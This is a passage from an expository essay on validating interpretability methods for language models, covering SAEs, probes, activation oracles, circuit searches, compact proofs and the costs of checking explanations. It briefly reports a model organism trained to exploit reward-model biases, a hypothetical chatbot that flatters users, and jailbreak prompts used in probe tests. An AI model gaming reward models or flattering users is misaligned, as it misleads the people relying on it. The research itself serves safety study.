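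These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, though they think someone would have to show why. The 85 circuits also passed only a test of sufficiency, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow them to one. A stricter rule would require a causal reason for leaving out each component, and the team recommends something like this.

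Rival explanations are a practical problem when they imply different predictions or repairs that matter to someone. Someone who only wants to predict and control the XOR network can use any explanation that lets them do so, as the paper acknowledges. But a developer who thinks the translation model's neuron detects doctors might retrain the model to remove a bias it doesn't have.

### Explanations that hold on one kind of input

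An explanation can also be right about the inputs researchers used to find it but wrong about others. For example, one circuit scored 0.93 on questions about the first object in a list but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

SAEs are prone to this because training minimises their average error over some collection of texts. Suppose a dictionary entry for refusing a request would lower the error by 0.5 on each text that contains a refusal. If one chat in 50 contains a refusal, the entry lowers the average error by 0.01. If only one web page in 100,000 does, the entry lowers the average by 0.000005, and training will probably use it for something more common. Two SAEs trained on different texts can therefore give different lists of the same model's concepts.

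Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a single model. A refusal feature they identified with chat data failed to generalise to web text. Steering has a similar weakness, since adding the same direction can work on one input and fail, or do something unintended, on another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case. It involves a model organism that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score replies during training. The model organism had learned about these biases from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. In earlier work, AI agents investigating this model succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the model's own data, but failed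 when the SAE's training texts left out the invented documents. In the new experiments, an SAE trained on generic text had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected them. A model may therefore still have a concept that is missing from an SAE's dictionary.

Probes can fail for much the same reason as the doctor neuron. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe a probe that was trained to recognise true statements using only affirmative sentences, such as "Paris is in France", and that others later found failed on negated sentences. Later work suggests that models have two relevant directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Roughly speaking, if $t$ is $+1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false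 one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative sentence and $-1$ for a negated one, the first direction carries $t$ and the second carries $tp$. When every training sentence has $p = 1$, $t$ and $tp$ are equal, so the probe may learn either direction or a mixture, but on negated sentences $t$ and $tp$ have opposite signs.

### Checks that a useless explanation can pass

Some checks are too easy to pass. In a test called simulatability, researchers give a person an explanation of a model and measure how well they can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Human volunteers are expensive, so researchers now often use a language model as the simulator.

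In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined how such simulators predict the answers of text classifiers, one of which sorts biographies by profession. Depending on the condition, a simulator received a description of the task, examples of the classifier's predictions, and various kinds of explanations, then predicted the classifier's answers on new texts. The team chose these texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label for each text would score 0.5.

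Simulators given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If a simulator agrees with a share $c$ of the classifier's correct answers and a share $e$ of its mistakes, its score is $(c + e)/2$. Since $c$ is at most 1, a score above 0.7 requires $e$ to be above 0.4. The simulators therefore reproduced more than 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets without seeing any of its predictions, presumably because the same texts confuse both.

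Adding explanations made only a small difference for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. For a classifier that had to choose between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method produced "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as a concept that counts towards "dentist", while another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counts against it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

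Researchers had tried to prevent guessing by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator had to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues got around this with a fake explanation that only names the predicted class, and it outscored every real method. The simulator could learn from it that Class_0 means "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier recognises one.

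Explanations helped simulators more on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where guessing is harder, so the study doesn't show that simulators ignore explanations. But a score of 0.712 means very little until researchers know what a simulator scores with no explanation, or with a worthless one.

Checks on a system's internals can also be too easy to pass. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip that engineers understand completely. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one of the games. A researcher who didn't know the design might have concluded that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game.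 That interpretation would have been wrong even though the ablation results were correct, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

### What activation verbalisers make up

Activation verbalisers come in two main designs. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a pair of models that they call a natural language autoencoder. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a second model, the reconstructor, sees only $z$ and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

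$$\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. In the finished pairs, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't reward the verbaliser for writing true sentences, and a false sentence can still help the reconstructor. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser claimed that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The text didn't mention that source, but the title is a good hint about the subject. When the team deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, followed by false but related claims, then irrelevant ones. These differences were too noisy for the team to determine whether any particular claim was true.

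Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the verbaliser's claims against the texts they described. They report false claims "at a substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring words compared with those that appeared once. These results cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can read. People use a verbaliser to find out what the model is computing, and the team has no error rate for claims about that.

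There is some causal evidence for the descriptions. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and related words instead, then steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. With strong enough steering, this worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The descriptions evidently contain something that affects the output, but with that success rate they could still contain many errors.

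Activation oracles have another problem. Much of their training is in identifying words near the activation, so an oracle can infer the surrounding text and answer from that. If it reports that the café owner hopes for approval, it may only have recovered the words "I've worked on this for two years" and drawn the obvious conclusion.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, in which one version gave all the facts and the other withheld something, for example the length and width of a swimming pool. From the model's reasoning on the complete problems they took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", and forced the model to produce the same fragments while it worked on the incomplete ones. The words were then identical, but only in the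 first case did the model have what it needed. Asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59 per cent of the fragments from complete problems, and it correctly named what was missing at most once. (The oracle may not deserve all the blame, since the model might not represent the missing fact at those particular words.)

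The same team asked an oracle which number the model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem. It replied "the number 10" for problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. In another experiment, on topics that are politically censored in China, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. It had apparently answered from its own knowledge, much as the simulators had done without explanations. The oracle also had some successes. When the researchers steered a model very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected this before the change was visible in the model's text.

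Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and made the answers more specific, but they write that their oracles "still hallucinate frequently". On a task in which the target model hides a secret word, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases still had an answer. This filter is useful if it is acceptable to have no answer in about four cases out of five. But it relies on the oracle's mistakes varying between attempts, and an oracle that answers "10" to every question might pass it.

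Bauer and colleagues also think earlier tests were too harsh on oracles. Jakkli and colleagues had found that an oracle could barely recognise sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. Bauer and colleagues attribute this largely to calibration, because the oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the oracle scores a randomly chosen sycophantic answer higher than an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. But Jakkli and colleagues had also reported AUCs, of 0.55 to 0.60. Unless they calculated these from bare yes-or-no answers, calibration can't fully explain their result, and the difference between the tasks may matter as much.

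### Friedman and Duede on severe tests

Friedman and Duede conclude that evidence from inside a model needs grounding in behavioural tests. They are writing about claims that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, rather than about verbalisers. Researchers typically list features a belief should have, such as being generally accurate and guiding behaviour, and then look for an internal state with those features.

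States other than belief have these properties too. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. During the trial, her acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with the other things she says, just as a belief would. The difference appears when the circumstances change, because acceptance depends on what is at stake in a particular context, while belief is supposed to follow the evidence everywhere. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could detect this difference. They would observe what the model does in many different situations, varying its instructions, available tools and earlier conversation.

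They want these tests to be severe, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis $H$ passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false, so that

$$P(\text{pass} \mid H \text{ is false}) \approx 0.$$

Observing behaviour also helps researchers choose their inputs. Friedman and Duede give an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming each other, and researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals resemble communication, whereas prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

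Friedman and Duede want to combine internal methods with behavioural analysis. Their argument seems to apply to verbalisers too, whose claims about a model's state are at least as hard to confirm with internal methods. But severe tests of such claims are difficult to design. Suppose a verbaliser reports that the chatbot praises the café plan because it has registered the owner's hope for approval. The company could have the owner write that she wants the plan harshly criticised, and see whether the praise stops. It probably would, but it would also stop if the report were false and the chatbot were simply following instructions.

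### Behavioural tests also leave rivals standing

Defenders of interpretability can reply that behavioural tests have the same weakness. No behavioural test, however severe, could distinguish the two adding networks. The company's original experiment also doesn't show whether authorship or effort accounts for the extra praise. Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context may not hold in another, and that their method will make only incremental progress.

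The reply works against anyone who uses a behavioural test to infer a cause or to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar conditions. It is much weaker when the question is how often the chatbot praises flawed café plans like those the company wrote. The company can answer that by counting, without knowing why the praise occurs, whereas an explanation has to be right about the cause. Showing that behavioural tests have gaps also doesn't make explanations more reliable.

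It does undermine the idea that behaviour should always settle whether an explanation is right. Testing the explanation of the adding networks requires an internal swap, and testing the one for the doctor neuron requires better-chosen sentences. To find out what $v$ stands for, the company could write new flawed plans, presenting some as the user's ten-minute work and others as a stranger's two-year work. It would count the praise for both kinds, then run the same plans again with $v$ deleted.

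## What checking costs, and when the cost is repaid

Those new plans would add to what the company spent on identifying $v$. An explanation costs money to find, validate and use. The cost of finding it covers everything the staff do before they have a hypothesis to test. Using it costs money because somebody has to work out what it implies for the next question, such as how the chatbot treats poems. A better tool may lower only one of these costs. An SAE, for instance, can supply thousands of candidate features, but researchers still have to show that the chatbot uses them.

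### Finding an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the reasoning for a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of some behaviour needs no more parameters than that, researchers could search for it in parallel with training, and the search shouldn't take longer than training does. Sometimes, though, an explanation is bigger than the model. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid's behaviour may require specifying a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that such a pattern only matters if it appears often enough in random grids, so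 a search that uses as much computation as the simulation would find it too.

ARC calls the conjecture plausible but has not proved it. Even if it is true, it would help the company little, because training a large model costs far more than anyone would spend on a question about café plans. ARC's explanations also needn't be readable by people, and ARC expects readable ones to be significantly harder to find.

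Automatic circuit searches have to check candidates along the way, so the number of checks matters. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares several searches. The standard one starts with the whole model, tries removing each component in turn, and makes the removal permanent if the behaviour survives. For 1,000 components, that takes 1,000 checks. Repeating the process until no single component can be removed may take about a million. A binary search needs about ten, but it only guarantees that at least one component in the circuit is necessary.

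Even the million-check search can leave useless parts in the circuit. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel out, leaving $x_2$. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. To be certain of finding the smallest circuit, someone may have to try every subset, and 50 components have about $10^{15}$ subsets. At a million checks per second, that would take 36 years.

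Cleverer searches can avoid much of this work in some cases, but probably not in all. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that understanding circuits is computationally hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the problem for artificial networks, and the binary search's modest target comes from their paper. These worst-case proofs show that no efficient method works on every possible network (given some widely believed assumptions), so a trained chatbot might be easier. Researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit. But if they use a shortcut without a guarantee, they have to check its result more carefully, which moves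 some of the work from finding the circuit to validating it.

### The price of a stricter check

Hadad and colleagues also measured how much computation a stricter check takes. They searched for circuits in small image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The looser version of the search compared each candidate circuit with the model on sampled images. The strict version used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no image within a small distance of the original makes the circuit's output differ from the model's by more than a set tolerance. To run the verifier, they joined a copy of the circuit and the model into one network that gives both the same input.

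The quick search took between 0.01 and 0.31 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, while the strict one took between 3 and 50 minutes, thousands of times longer. Of the quick search's circuits, which matched the model on the sampled images, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent also matched it on every slightly altered version of those images. All the strict search's circuits did, and they were at most about three components larger.

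These networks are tiny compared with a chatbot, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models. The company probably couldn't run the strict check on its chatbot, however much it spent. It could only run more samples and would have to decide when to stop.

Checking an explanation would take even more work for people outside the company, since they can't look at the activations. *Auditing local explanations is hard* considers auditors who ask a system for decisions, with an explanation of each, and look for inconsistencies. They may need an impractically large number of queries when the inputs have many dimensions. Auditing is harder when the explanations are more local. If each one covers only a few very similar loan applicants, an auditor will rarely find two applicants whose explanations could contradict each other.

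### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation can also reduce the work of checking. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the team could run a model on all of them and find its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent over 151 models. This behavioural test counts as a proof because it covers every input.

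They then used an explanation to write shorter proofs. The models have one attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number for each increase of 1 and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect. This let the team check only sequences with at most three different numbers and work out the worst a model could do on the rest. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation were even shorter, but gave weaker guarantees.

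| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Rely on the explanation of attention and copying as well | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. The guarantee drops because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would reduce the model's performance most. In practice, the unexplained parts behave like small random errors, but nobody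 knows how those errors combine, so the proof has to add them up as if they all pushed in the wrong direction. They consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs. The models they studied had only one layer, and such errors could accumulate across the many layers of a chatbot.

The operation counts also leave out the researchers' own work, which included reverse-engineering a model and devising 102 proof strategies. But they worked out the explanation on one model and only had to rerun the computation to reuse it on the other 150, which had the same design but different random starting weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring any mechanistic explanation, based on how tight a guarantee it supports and how short the proof is. Such a score would at least reflect how much computation checking takes.

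This is an exception to the sceptical argument, because checking the model through an explanation takes far less computation here than testing its behaviour completely. But most people who test a model don't want complete coverage, and they can sample instead.

### How short a complete explanation can be

Several recent theorems limit how much an explanation can simplify. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs, known as Kolmogorov complexity. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. This is true almost by definition, because a program that matches the model on every input cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so. An exact explanation can still be much shorter than a list of the model's weights, since a model can have far more weights than its behaviour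 requires. "Output the largest number" is much shorter than a list of the weights in Gross's transformer, but it is slightly wrong. An average model in that study fails on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an exact explanation would have to include those failures.

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends this to everything that comes with an explanation. The result applies to standalone explanations, which take inputs, produce outputs, and can be checked without access to the original model. Such an explanation may need a decoder for its terms, a rule for deciding which inputs it covers, a list of corrections, and a certificate that it is correct. If the whole package is exact, it can be turned into a program that simulates the behaviour, so it can be smaller than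 the shortest such program by at most a constant.

A local or approximate explanation avoids this limit only if the parts people tend to leave out are simple too. For example, the claim that the chatbot praises business plans more when the user wrote them is one sentence long, but to apply it, someone must decide whether a conversation is about a business plan and whether the user wrote the plan or pasted it in. The explanation is short if people find that easy, but if only another large language model can do it reliably, most of the complexity has moved into the second model. Experiments on a variety of models found large gaps between the visible explanation and the full package needed to apply it, and the paper recommends reporting "the whole ledger".

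This theorem rules out replacing the chatbot with something small and exact, which is close to what Rudin meant when she said that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model. But the company's explanation doesn't have to stand alone. Its staff can run the chatbot whenever they like, and the theorem doesn't prevent them from checking a short claim against it.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit that applies even to an explanation of a single reply. They call an explanation completely faithful if one can compute from it the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Suppose somebody has such an explanation of how the chatbot handles a question $x$. They can work out the probability $Q(y \mid x)$ that the chatbot gives to the right reply $y$, and then need only about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ more bits to single out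 $y$. The explanation and these extra bits together form a program that turns $x$ into $y$, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does this. If $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of that program, then, leaving out some small terms and a constant,

$$\text{length of explanation} - \log_2 Q(y \mid x) \;\geq\; C(y \mid x).$$

A good model gives the correct reply a high probability, which makes the second term small. If correct replies are also complex, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for a given use, and they want regulators to plan on that basis.

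How much this rules out depends on the outputs. A program can always contain the reply, so $C(y \mid x)$ can't be much larger than the reply. As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for a good reply about the café has 4,000 bits and the chatbot's probability for that reply accounts for 1,000 of them. The explanation then needs about 3,000 bits, or 430 characters of plain text, which is a short paragraph. If the figures for a detailed image were 1,000,000 and 100,000 bits, the explanation would need nearly 130,000 characters. The limit is much stricter if the explanation must also cover the model's internal states, which Suzuki and Wang allow for by counting them as part of the output. Their theorem doesn't cover partly faithful explanations, which they list as a subject for future work.

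Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a way to think about partial explanations. They split the length of a full description of the model into two parts:

$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{model} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

The second part is the cost of correcting the explanation until it matches the model. They recommend setting a tolerance for error and looking for the simplest explanation within it. They would also let people measure the error only on the inputs that matter to them. The company could then check its explanation of flattery without counting errors on questions about train timetables.

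Explaining one output can be harder to compute than explaining the whole model. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for computing several kinds of explanation of whole models, including neural networks. It also proves that computing even highly simplified versions of these explanations for single inputs is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

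### What a clean behavioural test is worth

Behavioural testing has its own costs, and they depend on how rare a failure the testers need to rule out. Suppose the company runs $n$ independent conversations and the chatbot never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

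since $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so $3/n$ is the 95 per cent upper bound. After 3,000 clean conversations, the company can put the rate below 0.1 per cent. For one in a million, it needs 3 million. If a single failure turns up, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and if the person or model grading the replies overlooks half of all failures, a clean result only gives $6/n$.

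At an invented price of a penny per graded conversation, the first test would cost £30 and the second £30,000. Whether the second is excessive depends on how much the chatbot is used. With 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 10,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in a million means 10. Neither test covers conversations that the company can't sample.

Ruling out rare failures takes as many random checks of an explanation as of the model itself. If the staff validate an explanation on 3,000 random conversations and all its predictions come true, the same formula applies to the explanation, which could still be wrong about one conversation in 1,000. To support a claim about one in a million, they would need either 3 million checks or an argument that covers inputs they haven't tried. Gross's proofs and Hadad's verifier provide such arguments, though so far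 only for very small networks.

Validation takes far fewer queries if a few errors are acceptable. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) deals with certificates, which are small sets of facts about an input that determine the output regardless of the other facts. Suppose a bank's model uses 50 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and someone claims it rejects everyone who has defaulted on a loan. A tester who can only query the model would have to try all $2^{49}$ combinations of the other facts, about 560 trillion, to rule out exceptions. If exceptions in up to 1 per cent of cases are acceptable, 300 randomly chosen applicants with a default are enough, provided the model rejects them all. Certificates that allow a small error are also generally much shorter.

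### A break-even calculation

Whether reusing an explanation makes up for the cost of finding and validating it depends on the numbers, which are invented in this example. Suppose the company spends £20,000 finding an explanation of its chatbot's flattery and £10,000 validating it. It then wants to know whether the chatbot flatters particular groups, such as poets, students and people who guess at the cause of their chest pains. Each question costs £50 to answer from the explanation and £300 to answer with a behavioural test, mainly because somebody has to write the test's prompts and check the grading.

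After $N$ questions, the company has spent $300N$ if it used behavioural tests and $30{,}000 + 50N$ if it used the explanation. These are equal when $N = 30{,}000/250 = 120$. In general, if $F$ is the cost of finding the explanation, $V$ the cost of validating it, $b$ the cost of a behavioural test and $u$ the cost of using the explanation once, the explanation pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F + V}{b - u}$$

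questions. With 30 questions the company should just run the tests, and with 500 it would save £95,000 by using the explanation.

Then the company releases a new version of the chatbot. Further training may have changed how the flattery arises, so the staff have to validate the explanation again for another £10,000, which takes 40 questions to recover. If they ask 60 questions about each version, they save £15,000 and spend £10,000 on validation each time, so they recover the original £20,000 after four versions. If they ask 30, they lose £2,500 on every version and never recover the £20,000. Suppose also that half the time the explanation no longer holds after the new training, and the staff have to find and validate another one. The expected cost per version is then £10,000 plus half of £30,000, or £25,000, and they need 100 questions per version to cover that.

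If AI agents took over the search and cut the cost of finding an explanation to £2,000, the first break-even point would fall from 120 questions to 48. Each new version would still need 40 questions to repay the validation, because the cost of checking would stay the same. A company that updates its chatbot often would therefore gain more from progress on validation than from progress on discovery.

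The calculation favours the explanation because it assumes that answers from the explanation are as reliable as test results. If 5 per cent of them are wrong and each mistake costs the company £2,000, the average cost of using the explanation rises to £150 per question, and the break-even point rises to 200. The calculation also assumes that a behavioural test always costs £300. That may be right for a new question, but a company that asks the same questions about every version already has the prompts and grading instructions. Running them again might cost £30, which is less than the £50 for using the explanation, and then the explanation never pays for itself. The explanation is most useful to a company that keeps asking new questions about a model that seldom changes.

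### What an explanation is worth in decisions

Counting questions treats every answer as equally valuable, but some answers make no difference to what anybody does. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves decisions. To apply their method, researchers have to specify the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score $u(a, s)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the person receives some information $v$ first, it is worth at most

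$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid v]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

The first term is the expected score of someone who sees $v$ and then chooses the best action. The second is the expected score of someone who has to choose without seeing it.

Suppose the company has to decide whether to launch its chatbot or retrain it first. Retraining costs £40,000 and removes the flattery. The staff think there is a 30 per cent chance that the chatbot flatters paying customers badly enough to lose the company £200,000. (These figures are invented too.) Launching without further information has an expected cost of £60,000, so they should retrain, at a cost of £40,000. Now suppose they can get an explanation that gives a warning for 80 per cent of bad chatbots and 10 per cent of good ones. They would retrain after a warning, which has a probability of 31 per cent, and launch otherwise,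 with a 6 per cent chance overall of launching a bad chatbot. Their expected cost is

$$0.31 \times 40{,}000 + 0.06 \times 200{,}000 = 24{,}400,$$

so the explanation is worth £15,600. That is about half of what it would cost to find and validate at the earlier prices. Even a perfect explanation would be worth only £28,000 for this one decision.

If the staff had thought there was only a 1 per cent chance of serious flattery, the same explanation would have been worth nothing, because they would have launched whatever it showed. Even after a warning, the chance would have risen to only about 7.5 per cent, making the expected loss from launching about £15,000, still well below the cost of retraining. An explanation is also worth nothing, however faithful it is, if it only repeats what the staff have already learned from a £300 behavioural test.

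Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed entirely from a model's input and output can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can only help people who would otherwise fail to make full use of the input and output. So to establish its practical value, researchers have to measure what people do with it rather than study the explanation alone. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

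They reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the system raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with seeing only its prediction. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words influenced the system. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People's own judgements already contained nearly all the useful information in those explanations. The team could have found this out by running a pilot without explanations.

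Guo and colleagues also applied their measure to SAEs. They trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. They then asked Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human judge, to decide from examples whether a model had been trained on the toxic comments. Showing the judge the most important SAE feature for each example did not change its accuracy, and showing it the top five raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points. An ideal reasoner could have got almost all the available information from the top three, so most of the potential value went unused. A person might have made better use of the features. The baseline was the same judge without the features, so the result doesn't show whether a few extra prompts to the model would have helped the judge more.

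## Interpretability against simpler methods when the behaviour is visible

The company with the flattering chatbot needs to compare an explanation with the best thing it could do without one, which is a more demanding comparison than the one Guo and colleagues made. Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, thinks that, as a rule of thumb, techniques based on interpretability are unlikely to beat the best ordinary machine learning when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect. Sycophancy is one of his examples.

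His reason is that ordinary machine learning needs only relevant inputs and some way to judge the outputs, such as labelled examples, demonstrations of good replies, or a grader who scores each reply. Training then adjusts a model until its outputs score well. Staff who can recognise flattery in a reply about a café already have what they need to label a few thousand replies and train a classifier to find other flattering ones, or to train the chatbot on candid replies until it stops flattering people. Both methods optimise directly for the result the staff want. An explanation would have to add something that the labels don't, despite leaving things out.

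Marks offers this as a heuristic, and it is hard to refute because he uses "ordinary machine learning" to mean the best method that fits the recipe, even if nobody has invented it yet. If an interpretability method wins, that might only be because nobody has tried hard enough to find a better ordinary one. This is roughly what happened in the research on SAE probes.

### Detecting harmful requests

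In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. It had invested heavily in SAEs without knowing how well they worked, since nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare them with. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already roughly match the alternatives on some useful task.

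The training data consisted of harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also turned some harmful texts into innocuous requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that weren't in the training data.

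The baseline was a plain linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The team compared it with probes that could use only one or a few SAE features, which they expected to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A plain probe can use thousands of numbers, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Restricting a probe to a few meaningful concepts should make this less likely.

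The plain probe had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a plain probe on the SAE's approximation $\hat{a}$ instead of the activations $a$. This made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but it lowered the AUC by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which means the probe's chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from less than one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The SAE had evidently discarded some information about harmful intent as reconstruction error.

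The SAEs did help before the main experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws from the data. That presumably helped the plain probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research and explore other directions, while keeping SAEs as one tool among several. They speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They would not have made this decision on the probing results alone, but other groups had reported similar failures at about the same time.

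### SAE probes on 113 datasets

One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested far more tasks. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each dataset, they simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. They did this once with five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, the researcher with the longer list should end up with better probes. Choosing the best probe on the test data would have been misleading, because somebody who tries enough SAE probes will find one that does well by luck.

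With plenty of training data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions.

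SAE features often did worse than plain probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who had read only the feature's label, which mentioned living rooms, would not have expected this.

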